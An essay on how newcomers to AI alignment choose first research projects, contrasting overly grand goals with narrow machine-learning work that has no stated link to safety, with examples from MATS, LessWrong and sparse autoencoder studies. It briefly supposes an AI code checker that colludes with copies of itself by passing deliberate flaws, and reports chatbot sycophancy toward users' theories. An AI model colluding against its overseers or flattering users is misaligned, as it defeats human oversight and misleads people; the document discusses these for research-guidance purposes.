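# How newcomers to AI alignment choose research problems: projects that are too grand and projects that do not bear on safety

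## What a first alignment project is and the two ways it goes wrong

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The first difficulty is stating those goals. Developers train a system against something they can measure, and the measure often leaves out part of what they wanted. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the familiar example of a company that wants its content recommender to benefit users but leaves "benefit" undefined and measures time spent on the platform, so material that makes people angry or addicted can score well. Alignment researchers worry most about capable systems that act on their own, where a wrong goal could do serious and lasting harm and good behaviour in tests may not carry over into use. Some study the inner workings of models, some build tests and monitors, and others prove theorems about idealised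 agents. The wider field of AI safety also covers deliberate misuse and the rules governments or companies might adopt, and programmes for newcomers often include both fields.

A newcomer is anyone choosing one of their first alignment research projects, whether a second-year student or an engineer with twenty years of experience. Newcomers' projects can go wrong in two ways that have little to do with talent or effort. Some people set out to solve the whole alignment problem and can't name anything they could work on this month. Others improve a narrow machine-learning result and can't explain how that would make any AI system safer.

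### How newcomers come to a first project

Some newcomers start independently. One researcher, writing in 2026 in *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline*, spent eight months on a first paper in the field, working with one collaborator. It took two weeks to become convinced that the idea was possible, four months to build and measure, and another four months for writing up and what the researcher calls strategic mistakes. A workshop on machine learning security accepted the paper.

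Small grants can pay for this kind of work without providing a supervisor. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, had made 77 such grants, totalling a little over $50,000, when it announced it would expand the scheme. Most paid for computing, typically a few hundred dollars at a time.

Students often begin in a university group. The student-run AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, for example, offers reading and discussion fellowships as well as independent projects. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which recruits founders for new groups, cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. The Seeding Initiative counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

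Mentored programmes vary a good deal in size. In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, a participant spends 25 hours on a project and meets with about eight peers and an expert for an hour each week. LASR Labs, in London, puts people into teams of three or four under an experienced researcher, and each team writes a paper in 13 weeks.

Much of the available data on newcomers comes from a larger programme, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks on a project with one or more mentors, and may then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, up from the 98 and 57 listed in its *Summer 2025*. MATS (2026) announced its first autumn cohort and a move to three fellowships a year. Its home page, *Advance your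 career in AI alignment & security*, lists 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 research papers.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or roughly one in eighteen, received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its own selection data (MATS, 2026). Applicants first went through central screening, and then individual streams made the final decisions. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors who select and supervise their own fellows around a shared research agenda. MATS likens applying to a stream to applying to a PhD supervisor.

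Joining a stream therefore settles part of a fellow's choice of problem, but how much depends on the mentors. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In another, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, the mentor and fellows discuss possible topics and aim to choose one by the second week.

### Threat models, theories of impact and first steps

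A newcomer needs a way to judge a project before spending months on it. Suppose a software company has AI agents write most of its code and uses another copy of the same model to check the code.

A *threat model* is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. For this company, one threat model might be that the copy doing the checking recognises the other copy's work and lets deliberate flaws through, until the agents have access to systems that nobody meant them to control.

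A *theory of impact* is the chain of steps from a project's result to lower risk. Many researchers and programmes call this a "theory of change". For example, if a researcher showed that a checker from another developer catches deliberate flaws that the copy misses, the company would have a reason to switch checkers, and fewer such flaws would go undetected.

A *tractable first step* is work that the researcher can finish in days or weeks and whose result would change what they do next. In this case the researcher could put fifty known flaws into short programs, half of them written by the model and half by other models, and compare how many the checker reports in each half. A large gap would justify a bigger experiment, while no gap would be a reason to rethink the threat model or the test.

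The result of a first step should change something, which rules out a lot of activity that feels like progress. Reading twenty papers takes a few weeks and may be well worth doing, but it rarely counts as a first step, because the reader usually had no plan that the papers could have overturned.

A first step can also be much smaller than the question behind it. One of Levine's open problems concerns programs that read each other's source code and cooperate only after finding a proof that the other will cooperate too. The problem is to determine how long they must be allowed to search. Levine suggests that before attempting a general answer, a mathematician could take two specific programs, limit the length of the proofs they may use, and record the smallest limit at which they cooperate. This computation has a definite end and would give some early indication of whether the required proof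 length stays manageable.

### Two tests of a project

These definitions raise two separate questions. Can this researcher take a first step, and is there a credible path from the result to lower risk?

Programmes already ask the people they support how their project would reduce risk and what they can feasibly do. AI Safety Camp, where project leaders recruit small teams, uses a proposal template with one prompt about how success would reduce risk from advanced AI and another that reads "What's the first step?". MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), a form that fellows complete partway through the fellowship, has separate parts for the theory of change and for attainable activities.

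Whether a first step exists depends on the person as well as the problem. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Alon (2009) says feasibility depends on the researcher's skills and the technology in the lab. The same is true in alignment, where an experiment that needs a large computing budget may be a fine first project inside a company but a hopeless one for a student with a laptop. The question about risk, by contrast, concerns only what would follow if the project succeeded, so a project with almost no chance of success can still pass.

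Four invented projects cover the possible combinations.

| | Credible path to lower risk | No credible path to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| First step available | Measure whether an AI code checker misses more flaws in the work of its own copies than in the work of other models. | Cut an image classifier's error on a standard test set from 4.1% to 3.9% by adjusting the training schedule, on the ground that reliable AI is safer AI. |
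| No first step available | Find a training method that keeps an AI system, however capable, faithful to its developers' intentions. | Find a training method that always reaches the best possible score on its objective, for a network of any size. |

The code-checking project passes both tests. The search for a method that keeps every AI system faithful is an *overly grand project*, one that takes on all or a very large part of the alignment problem with no tractable first step. Success would clearly matter, but the newcomer who proposes it has no experiment they can run now, and after three months will have no good way to tell whether they are any closer.

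The image-classifier project is a *safety-irrelevant project*, meaning a feasible project that someone presents as safety research although nobody has stated a credible theory of impact for it. A competent programmer might finish it in two weeks, but nobody has explained which harm the extra 0.2 percentage points would prevent, or who would act differently after learning about them. "Reliable AI is safer AI" is too general an explanation, since it would justify almost any improvement to almost any model. The label depends on the arguments made so far, so it would no longer apply if someone later gave a good one.

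The search for a perfect training method is too grand a project for a newcomer whose only plan is to read about optimisation. It also does not bear on safety, even if it succeeds. The trouble with the content recommender lay in the objective the company chose, which was time on the platform. A recommender with the highest possible score on that objective would serve its users no better, and might well serve them worse.

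This last case shows that a project can fail in both ways at once, so the two failures are not opposite ends of a scale from too ambitious to too modest. A newcomer cannot fix a project just by making it more or less ambitious. If the newcomer cuts the perfect training method down to networks with a dozen parameters, the project gains a first step but remains as far from any threat model as before. The code-checking project does well, whatever its size, because someone has worked out both what to do first and who would use the answer.

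Alon noticed something similar in science at large. He plots problems by feasibility and interest, and places many current projects among those that are both difficult and of low interest. He attributes this partly to a belief that hard equals good. This is an experienced scientist's impression, and he offers no count to support it. His interest axis measures the expected gain in knowledge rather than safety. A perfect training method would fascinate many mathematicians, and so would rank high on interest, but it would still fail the test of a path to lower risk.

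### Why the choice matters to a newcomer

The most obvious harm from a bad choice is wasted time. Alon warns that a typical project takes years even when it looks like it will take months, and he forbids new members of his lab to commit to a problem in their first three months. He argues that a week spent choosing can save months or years later. Few newcomers to alignment have time to follow his rule. A MATS fellow who did would reach the end of the main fellowship just as they were allowed to commit to a problem, and fellows in one large group of streams get about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences. The independent researcher who needed eight months for one workshop paper had more freedom, but a bad choice could have wasted those months.

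Newcomers also have less judgment to rely on than established scientists when choosing a problem. Researchers call this judgment "research taste," and people have little chance to develop it before their first project.

The project then shapes what they learn. BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* advises people who can already code to try real work before they spend long on general study, because a project shows them which skills they need. Those skills differ across the field. MATS found that its streams on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) gave most weight to applicants' mathematics and research skills, while its streams on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. These preferences do not establish what the work itself demands. Still, a newcomer who spends half a year on one kind of project will probably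 be a stronger candidate for some streams than for others, perhaps without intending to.

Finally, a first project becomes part of a public record. BlueDot promises participants in its sprint that their write-up will serve as a "public signal of your skills", and it reports that hiring managers in government, non-profits and AI companies call an excellent project one of the strongest signals a candidate can offer. BlueDot gives no figures for this, and it has some interest in the claim because it runs project courses. Data from MATS partly support it. Across several cohorts, an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal MATS found. But application features together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, so a mentor can infer rather little from even a good record.

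Newcomers build a record of this kind by finishing work, so the two failures affect them differently. An overly grand project may leave them with nothing to show in their next application. A project that doesn't bear on safety can still lead to a tidy paper, and perhaps a job offer, without anyone having asked which risk it reduces. MATS checks this to some extent by scoring applicants on their theory of change, and considers the score an effective screen that takes little effort, though not one to trust blindly. A newcomer working alone has to find someone else to ask which risk the project reduces.

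## Projects that take on the whole alignment problem

### A large goal and no first step

Suppose two newcomers both want AI systems that can reliably judge each other's plans. One proposes to train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans, and sets aside the spring for reading and thinking about how to do it. The other has written twenty plans for maintaining a company's servers, ten of which would secretly give an outsider the passwords. By the end of the week, she will know how many of the ten flawed plans a current model catches and how often it objects to a sound one. She needs subtler flaws if it catches all ten, but if it catches two, she can look for what those two have in common.

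The two newcomers' goals are equally large, but only the first newcomer's project is overly grand, because it lacks a tractable first step. A vast goal is merely ambitious if there is an informative experiment to run this week. People with small goals can also lack a first step, but usually for a simpler reason, such as too little computing power, and a better-equipped researcher could take over the project unchanged. Giving an overly grand project to someone else rarely helps, because it consists of little more than the goal.

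People with overly grand projects are usually busy, which makes it hard for them to notice that the project is too grand. They draw diagrams, define terms and write long documents, but a diagram of the alignment problem can't prove them wrong the way a count of missed flaws can.

### The ideas newcomers start with

In September 2022 some people were urging funders to support almost anyone who wanted to try alignment research, much as a venture capital fund backs many start-ups and profits from the few that succeed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was training about a dozen MATS participants that summer, replied in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) that this strategy requires bets that succeed or fail independently. He thought newcomers' bets were far from independent, because most newcomers proposed the same things.

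The most common proposal was to train an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another model's internals, pointing out problems in another AI's plan, or helping design an aligned system. Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning started with some version of this. People less familiar with the existing arguments suggested training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appeared until none were left. More theoretical newcomers tended to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave, or a cooperative variant of it. Wentworth's own first idea was a version of the cooperative variant. He also guessed that most newcomers needed about five years to get from there to plausibly useful work.

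Both numbers are personal impressions. Wentworth calls the post highly subjective and tentative, and he says he based the five-year figure on very limited data. He does not report counting first ideas or tracking the people who had them. The five-year figure also depends on what he counts as useful, so a researcher who thought more highly of the starting ideas would give a shorter time.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the machine-learning proposals were all reasonable directions for someone who wanted to work on the open problems they raise. But he objected that a newcomer who offers one as a way to solve alignment has named an entire research topic. Nicholas Kross, a commenter, wrote that his own research ideas had also really been research topics. He had concluded this after a conversation at a conference in which someone played the part of Wentworth, and a chance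 meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

If the idea is bad, the newcomer should drop it, but if it is a topic rather than a question, the newcomer should keep it and look for a question within it, as the woman with the twenty server plans did. Hubinger's diagnosis is closer to the definition of an overly grand project, which doesn't depend on whether the goal is good.

Radford Neal worried about newcomers relying on more experienced people to tell them which ideas are bad. A newcomer might propose one plan after another, hear each time why it will fail, and eventually arrive at something nobody has thought of. But one of those dismissals may have rested on a mistake, and the field may need somebody to notice it. Neal thought a newcomer was more likely to question a dismissal read in a paper than one heard from a mentor. Wentworth answered that he gives his mentees very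 little feedback on the substance of their ideas, because he doesn't want them to defer to him, and that he prefers them to look for flaws in their plans with peers. This addresses the worry about deference, but it does less to catch a mistake that the peers share, perhaps because they have all read the same posts.

Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought the field too quick to dismiss untested ideas. For example, he said he had yet to see a clear account of why rewarding an AI for making people smile was certain to fail, though he granted that it was a terrible idea and probably would. Wentworth replied that nobody will prove a plan hopeless in a field without settled theory, and that most people should still skip the unlikely plans and leave one or two researchers to check them. He also argued that a plan has to survive problems nobody has foreseen. A single example of failure can therefore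 count for more than its own probability, because it often represents a whole class of failures. This is a sound reason to distrust a fragile plan as a complete solution, but a weaker reason to avoid studying it, since a researcher may learn a good deal from how it fails.

Some of the ideas on Wentworth's list have since become ordinary practice. Training on human feedback, for example, is now a standard stage in making a chatbot. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a guide requested by a moderator of the discussion site LessWrong, describes the usual method, in which people rate a model's replies in many conversations and developers train it towards the replies that score well. The method produced useful assistants but did not solve alignment, and it can cause sycophancy, a tendency to side with users even when they are wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025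 after users complained of this, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts.

Using AI to align AI has become a research area. LessWrong keeps an index of posts about it, with entries from 2022 to 2026. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote two of the early ones. The first came out five months before Wentworth's post, and the second, published that December, defended OpenAI's approach. So when newcomers proposed the idea in 2022, at least one senior researcher supported it. MATS also now runs streams on oversight, where fellows study how to supervise AI systems.

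This supports Hubinger's advice to newcomers, since researchers have found many smaller questions within what Wentworth called bad ideas. It does not refute Wentworth, who doubted that such plans would solve alignment but did not predict how many people would work on them.

### Three projects in three weeks

Garrett, Chu and Johannes were fellows in the second round of MATS, with Wentworth as their mentor. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, they describe settling on three different projects in three weeks.

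They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew an arrow down to each problem that makes alignment hard, and then did the same for each of those problems. Each of them built a tree alone. They merged the trees, looked for broader problems that many branches shared, extended the result separately and merged it again. They kept finding that they had no exact mathematical definition, or "True Name", for concepts such as agency, optimisation and value, so they decided to look for a general procedure that would find the True Name of any concept.

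The fellows planned to test the procedure on simpler concepts, such as roundness, or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile. They would ask people to define these concepts using the procedure, and see how good the definitions were. If it worked, they hoped to apply it to agency and the rest.

Wentworth told them the plan was the best he had heard yet. They dropped it anyway, after reading E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability and talking to the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Looking back, they thought the project had too little contact with reality, because they would have learned mostly from other people's attempts to use their method.

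True Names is a borderline case. The fellows could probably have drafted a procedure and tried it on a few friends within a week or two. But if the friends had come up with a poor definition of roundness, the fellows could not have told whether the procedure was at fault, the friends were at fault, or roundness was a bad guide to agency. A trial with that result would not have been a tractable first step, because the fellows still would not have known what to do next.

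Their second plan was to develop a better version of information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. They meant to adapt either logical induction or infra-Bayesianism, two existing theories of reasoning under uncertainty. Yudkowsky asked them for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment. They didn't have a good one, and the project ended there. He was asking for more than a theory of impact, since a result can lower risk without solving alignment, but a good example would also have given them a theory of impact.

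The third plan was the first to involve an experiment on an AI system. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, seems to make language models more "agentic", or more inclined to pursue goals. The fellows proposed to examine how this training changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and whether the changes were concentrated in a few places. They then wanted to form conjectures about what makes a system an agent. They wrote that nobody had convinced them this was a bad use of their time, and they invited readers to try.

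One reader argued that agency is probably a complicated property of a whole network, and that it depends on other properties, such as having goals, that nobody can yet measure well in networks either. Training can change a model's skills and goals as well as its agency, and it moves some weights more or less at random, so the fellows would see many changes without knowing which ones mattered. They could try to separate these changes with further comparisons, for example by retraining an already agentic model towards a new goal that needed no new skills. But the reader warned that they would then be taking on an entire existing research agenda by themselves, and suggested looking for simpler problems in much smaller networks.

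They replied that they could restore chosen parts of the network to their earlier values and watch what happened. A chess-playing model might then choose different moves, or even illegal ones, and they could learn from that without an exact definition of agency. The commenter compared this to disturbing clumps of atoms in an early transistor calculator to learn how it divides, without knowing that the atoms form transistors.

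The people in this exchange disagreed about whether anyone could interpret the experiment's result. That is harder to settle in advance than whether the fellows could run the experiment, which nobody doubted. The chess version was at least quick to try, and a week of baffling results would have been a reason to accept the commenter's advice about smaller networks.

In a footnote written in code, the fellows explain that Wentworth praised True Names because it was among the first projects in the cohort that he looked at, and the others were even worse. He was comparing it with the other projects, but they took his praise to mean that it was worth doing. A newcomer who asks a mentor which of several plans is best will get an answer even if none of them is any good. The misunderstanding wasted little time in this case, since the fellows had abandoned two projects and begun a third before the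 end of their third week.

### Solving the whole problem as an exercise

Some advice to newcomers seems to recommend what the definition counts as a failure. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) warns against working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help with alignment as a whole. As a remedy, it suggests trying to solve the whole alignment problem. A newcomer, perhaps with a few friends, proposes a solution, looks for a way to break it, patches it and repeats the process, recording the moves in a "game tree". Another of the seven traps is starting projects, often of three months or more, without a clear theory of change.

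The two pieces of advice are compatible because the exercise can teach a newcomer about the problem even if they don't solve it. Its advocates expect the solutions to be poor. They want the newcomer to learn which barriers cause one proposal after another to fail, and to form their own view of the problem rather than adopt one from somebody senior.

The exercise also has a tractable first step. A newcomer can write a proposal in the morning, have a friend show why it fails by lunch, and spend the afternoon fixing it or trying a different one. Each round shapes the next. The newcomer who set aside the spring for reading gets no comparable feedback, although both are nominally working on the same problem.

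*7 traps* sets no time limit for the exercise, but a MATS fellow who spent three days on it would use about a twentieth of a twelve-week fellowship and have the rest for a better-informed choice of project. Three months would use the whole fellowship. It could also make barriers harder to recognize, because someone who has spent that long on a solution has a strong reason to treat a recurring barrier as one more thing to patch, while someone doing a short exercise can stop there, having learned what the main barriers are.

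There is little evidence on how well the exercise works. Wentworth included a version of it in his training, and he thought the training had helped his fellows a great deal. Garrett and colleagues, who were among those fellows, learned little from the exercise about what to work on. Their criticisms tended to apply only to the proposal at hand, and they mostly argued about whether a given problem affected it. They preferred their own tree, which starts from problems instead of solutions, though it was also the tree that led them to True Names.

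### Grand theories written with chatbots

The exercise works only if someone tries to break the proposal. Since 2025, many people have instead developed sweeping theories in long conversations with chatbots, which usually help extend a theory without trying to break it.

LessWrong has the best public record of this, because its moderators read new users' first posts. In July 2025, the moderator Raemon wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an "emergent, recursive" process they believed they had discovered while talking to a model. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8 a day for the previous month, up from less than 1 earlier. Most of these posts were about the supposed awakening of a chatbot, so the figures are not a count of alignment theories. The two subjects do overlap, since *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* lists several signs that a reader may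 need its advice, and one is having discovered with a chatbot a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion".

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* argues that models encourage such theories because of how they are trained. Developers can reward a model for correct answers when those answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics. For a question such as whether a theory of alignment is promising, they rely largely on what people approve of. Models are also very good at inferring from small cues what kind of conversation a person wants. Someone who writes like a serious researcher about to solve a fundamental problem will tend to get replies that treat them as one, whether or not the theory is good.

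Agreement from a chatbot can gradually take the place of criticism. When a newcomer describes a half-formed idea, the chatbot might praise it and name its central concept. If they ask whether the idea also applies to another problem, the chatbot supplies an extension. After some weeks the theory has many parts, and the newcomer may start to see its size as evidence for it. Someone who has no concrete first step would eventually run out of things to do without a chatbot, which is unpleasant but informative. Because the chatbot can always help write another section, they can keep expanding the theory without testing any of it.

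Asking a model for harsh criticism does not help much either. The guide points out that a critic who attacks everything is no more useful than one who praises everything, since neither responds to the quality of the idea. In mid-2025, its author thought models were ill suited to judging ideas at all. Models have improved a great deal since, but it is unclear how often they still flatter bad research ideas. In a 2026 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. Because the rate varies so much by subject, neither figure is a safe guide to conversations about research.

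A companion guide from September 2025, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), gives models a larger role. eggsyntax advises readers to ask a different model, with memory and personalisation switched off, for a critical assessment of their theory without revealing whose work it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. eggsyntax also advises them not to show a bad review to the model that helped write the theory, since it will probably explain the criticism away.

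Next, eggsyntax asks the theory's author to state a specific hypothesis that a quantitative experiment could prove wrong, publish its predictions in advance, and then run the experiment. If that would cost too much or take too long, eggsyntax advises shrinking the hypothesis until it is testable. For someone with a complete theory of alignment, this is probably the most valuable instruction in the guide, because it would give them a first step. The theory is also most likely to fail at this step, since many of the theories eggsyntax had read were worded too loosely to yield a definite prediction.

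Commenter Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science begins without a hypothesis or an experiment. Researchers also build instruments, collect observations and find simpler explanations for known results. Steiner would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. This is a fairer description of science, and it leaves room for theoretical work on alignment. But eggsyntax was reluctant to soften the rule, arguing that people misled by a chatbot would decide that their own theory was an exception. The stricter version seems the better rule of thumb for a newcomer with a very large theory and no test of it.

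LessWrong's rules mainly cover how posts are written. Its first policy, from March 2025, required people who used AI to add significant value of their own and to vouch for everything in the result. A later note barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text. The March 2026 revision requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block, and software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled AI writing. The moderators reason that readers want to know what the author believes. An author who can't say why they are confident in a claim, because a model wrote it, can't really defend it or learn from an objection.

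Authors may still use a model to find facts and develop arguments, provided they write the text themselves. Some established researchers wanted looser rules. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, dictates rough drafts, has a model rewrite them and then edits the result. He feared that a label would lead readers to dismiss the work, but the moderators told him that his posts were fine. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, chose to label posts automatically based on a detector's score.

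These rules can't separate a good theory from a bad one, and readers who suspect AI use may object to that instead of criticizing the theory. On LessWrong, justismills described a "weak moral panic" in which people blame a writer's use of chatbots before considering more likely explanations. A newcomer whose theory is wrong needs to know where it goes wrong, and a complaint about the prose doesn't explain that.

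Some of the notices that LessWrong moderators attach to rejected posts include advice about scope. In their notice on Ethoshift's *Why user-side expectations may shape AI coherence more than alignment theory*, the moderators caution that models tend to agree with whatever a user says, and they recommend "much narrower topics" for any further submission. In another notice, they suggest a short piece built on the author's strongest argument instead of a long, comprehensive essay.

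By early 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more that reported months of machine-learning experiments done with a model's help. The authors had, for example, removed parts of a network or altered the signals passing through it, and recorded what changed. Many said that they were not experts but had made a good-faith effort to check their results. The work looked plausible at a glance, and moderators sometimes disagreed about whether a post was legitimate. The authors had found experiments they could do, but they usually didn't explain why those experiments should interest anyone.

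## Narrow machine-learning projects with no stated link to safety

The people who submitted months of experiments on model internals to LessWrong had more trouble explaining why the work mattered than finding experiments to run. Many trained researchers who describe their work as safety research also have trouble explaining why it matters.

### Work that only looks irrelevant

From outside, some worthwhile work looks much like a safety-irrelevant project, because it too comes without a clear theory of impact.

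Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, advises beginners in interpretability to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as reproducing a published result and extending it a little. He tells them not to worry about novelty. Such exercises need no theory of impact, because their purpose is to teach the person doing them. A project like this becomes safety-irrelevant if the learner continues it for another four months and submits the result as a contribution to safety, without having found a better reason for the work than practice.

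The path from basic science to lower risk can be long and uncertain, but a researcher can still describe it. Someone might study how models store facts, betting that a lie detector will one day have to compare what a model says with what it has stored. The bet could easily fail, but other people can argue with it, and the researcher can name findings that would make them give it up. Some researchers would not require even this explanation for curiosity-driven work.

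Other projects are useful but badly explained. Suppose a newcomer improves a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers to detect, say, a harmful request, and the write-up reports only the higher accuracy. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, expect that developers could use such probes to monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. If the newcomer's probe would suit that job, the project already has a credible theory of impact, and the newcomer can keep the project and explain this use in the introduction.

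### How people end up there

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* describes newcomers who adopt a proxy goal, something that seems to serve their real goal, and then lose sight of the real one. Its examples include getting better at machine learning, replicating a paper, and even solving "inner alignment", the problem of making the goal a model learns match the goal its training rewarded. Proxy goals can be sensible, but newcomers run into trouble when they can't say which problem a new skill is for or how they would know they had learned enough. The guide also warns that people who insist on a complete story about impact before doing anything may do nothing.

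A commenter doubted that this was good advice for a young field. They thought useful innovations had often come from broadly educated people and from scattered research with no very high-level goal. That may be true of fields, which can benefit from a few lucky projects among many, but it is less helpful to a newcomer who has to pick one project and has no reason to expect it to be lucky.

Some proxy goals are harder to give up because they come with a score. A researcher trying to raise a score learns every day or two whether the latest change worked. A higher score on a benchmark that other people use is also an obvious subject for a paper, and newcomers have good reason to want one because programmes such as MATS give publications a lot of weight in selection. Asking who would act differently because of the result doesn't produce a score, and the answer may weaken the case for the paper.

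In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that word for presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. They suggest that companies do it for public relations and researchers do it to win grants. They also think that people tend to count anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, but they don't measure how much each of these contributes. This last tendency may matter most for newcomers, because someone who extends a famous team's paper gets the safety label without having to argue that the work bears on safety. The team may have stopped believing that argument by the time the newcomer reads the paper.

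### Sparse autoencoders

This happened with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which became one of the most popular subjects in interpretability. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that researchers often study, the list has 2,304 numbers. People hoped to read the model's concepts from these lists, but a single number often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called *superposition*, was that a model has more concepts than numbers to hold them, so it represents concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many numbers.

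An SAE is a second network meant to separate the patterns. It converts the activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from the few entries that aren't. The rebuilt activations are z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where z₁, z₂ and so on are the active entries and d₁, d₂ and so on are their patterns. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding the activations inaccurately and for using too many entries. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will correspond to one concept that a person can recognise, such as legal terminology.

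SAEs therefore come with two ready-made scores, reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. A new design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B in about 12 hours each on a single high-end chip. A newcomer who rents one such chip can train a new design overnight and compare its scores with the old one's the next day.

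Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It found designs that reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity but had difficulty saying what the reductions meant. The team thought perfect reconstruction was desirable but highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a researcher could do with slightly less of it. In late 2025, the team judged that in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that inspired this work, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable in general. Google DeepMind has since moved the team from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, with progress measured on proxy tasks.

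The team had a theory of impact for SAEs as a whole, since a readable version of any activation would make many safety problems easier, but it had no reason to think that a somewhat lower error would bring that closer. These were experienced researchers at a well-funded laboratory, so newcomers who chase the same scores are not showing unusually poor judgment. But newcomers have less time to recover, because a MATS fellow has only about twelve weeks, while a large team can change direction after a year.

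### Testing whether SAEs help

To find out whether SAEs were useful, Smith and colleagues tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They thought SAEs might have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) that the classifiers had not seen. Some prompts looked harmful but only asked for something innocent, such as a copy of the text in capital letters.

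An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it classified familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on the new ones, and extra training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded information the task needed. The SAEs did help the team notice flaws in the training data, such as formatting that revealed which prompts were harmful. The team lowered the priority of SAE research and advised others to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

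Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, researchers in Nanda's MATS stream, tested a similar question more broadly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe collecting 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They picked the best ordinary method for each task, then added SAE classifiers to the options and measured whether the results improved. They tried this with little data, with wrong labels and in other conditions they expected to favour SAEs, and found no advantage.

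Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept disappearing when they looked for a better method to compare against. In one experiment, combining SAE features across a whole passage raised the share of tasks on which SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary method could also use the whole passage. They concluded that researchers need to test interpretability methods on practical tasks against strong alternatives.

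One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might fail these tests, because the experiments used one layer for every task and the model might not represent a headline's prominence in a simple form at that layer. Another commenter granted that the results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover things they weren't looking for. Both points narrow the conclusion to tasks where the researcher already knows what to detect.

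Later work raised doubts about the scores themselves. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an SAE found. In their more realistic setting, four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers then trained SAEs for real models while holding some parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and were slightly better at changing chosen facts in a model's answers. If a newcomer's project raises the score on such a test by 0.01, that improvement is smaller than the 0.03 gap between normal and partly random SAEs.

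*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the field's standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points. On many of the tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner determined largely by chance. On two kinds of test, SAEs that had trained for longer could score lower.

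Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin compared reliably distinguished the SAE variants, and four of those measured reconstruction, which is easy to measure precisely but hard to interpret. The most reliable of the other three uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test whether SAEs were useful. Their work therefore also gave SAE designers a better way to compare SAEs.

### Nanda's list of fads

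In September 2025, Nanda warned newcomers about interpretability topics that had been popular for a year or so and then run into their limits. People arriving in the field kept choosing them because they were catching up on older papers. He listed three, and had worked on some of them himself:

- **Toy models trained on simple algorithms.** Researchers had already shown that such models are sometimes understandable, and Nanda doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real ones.
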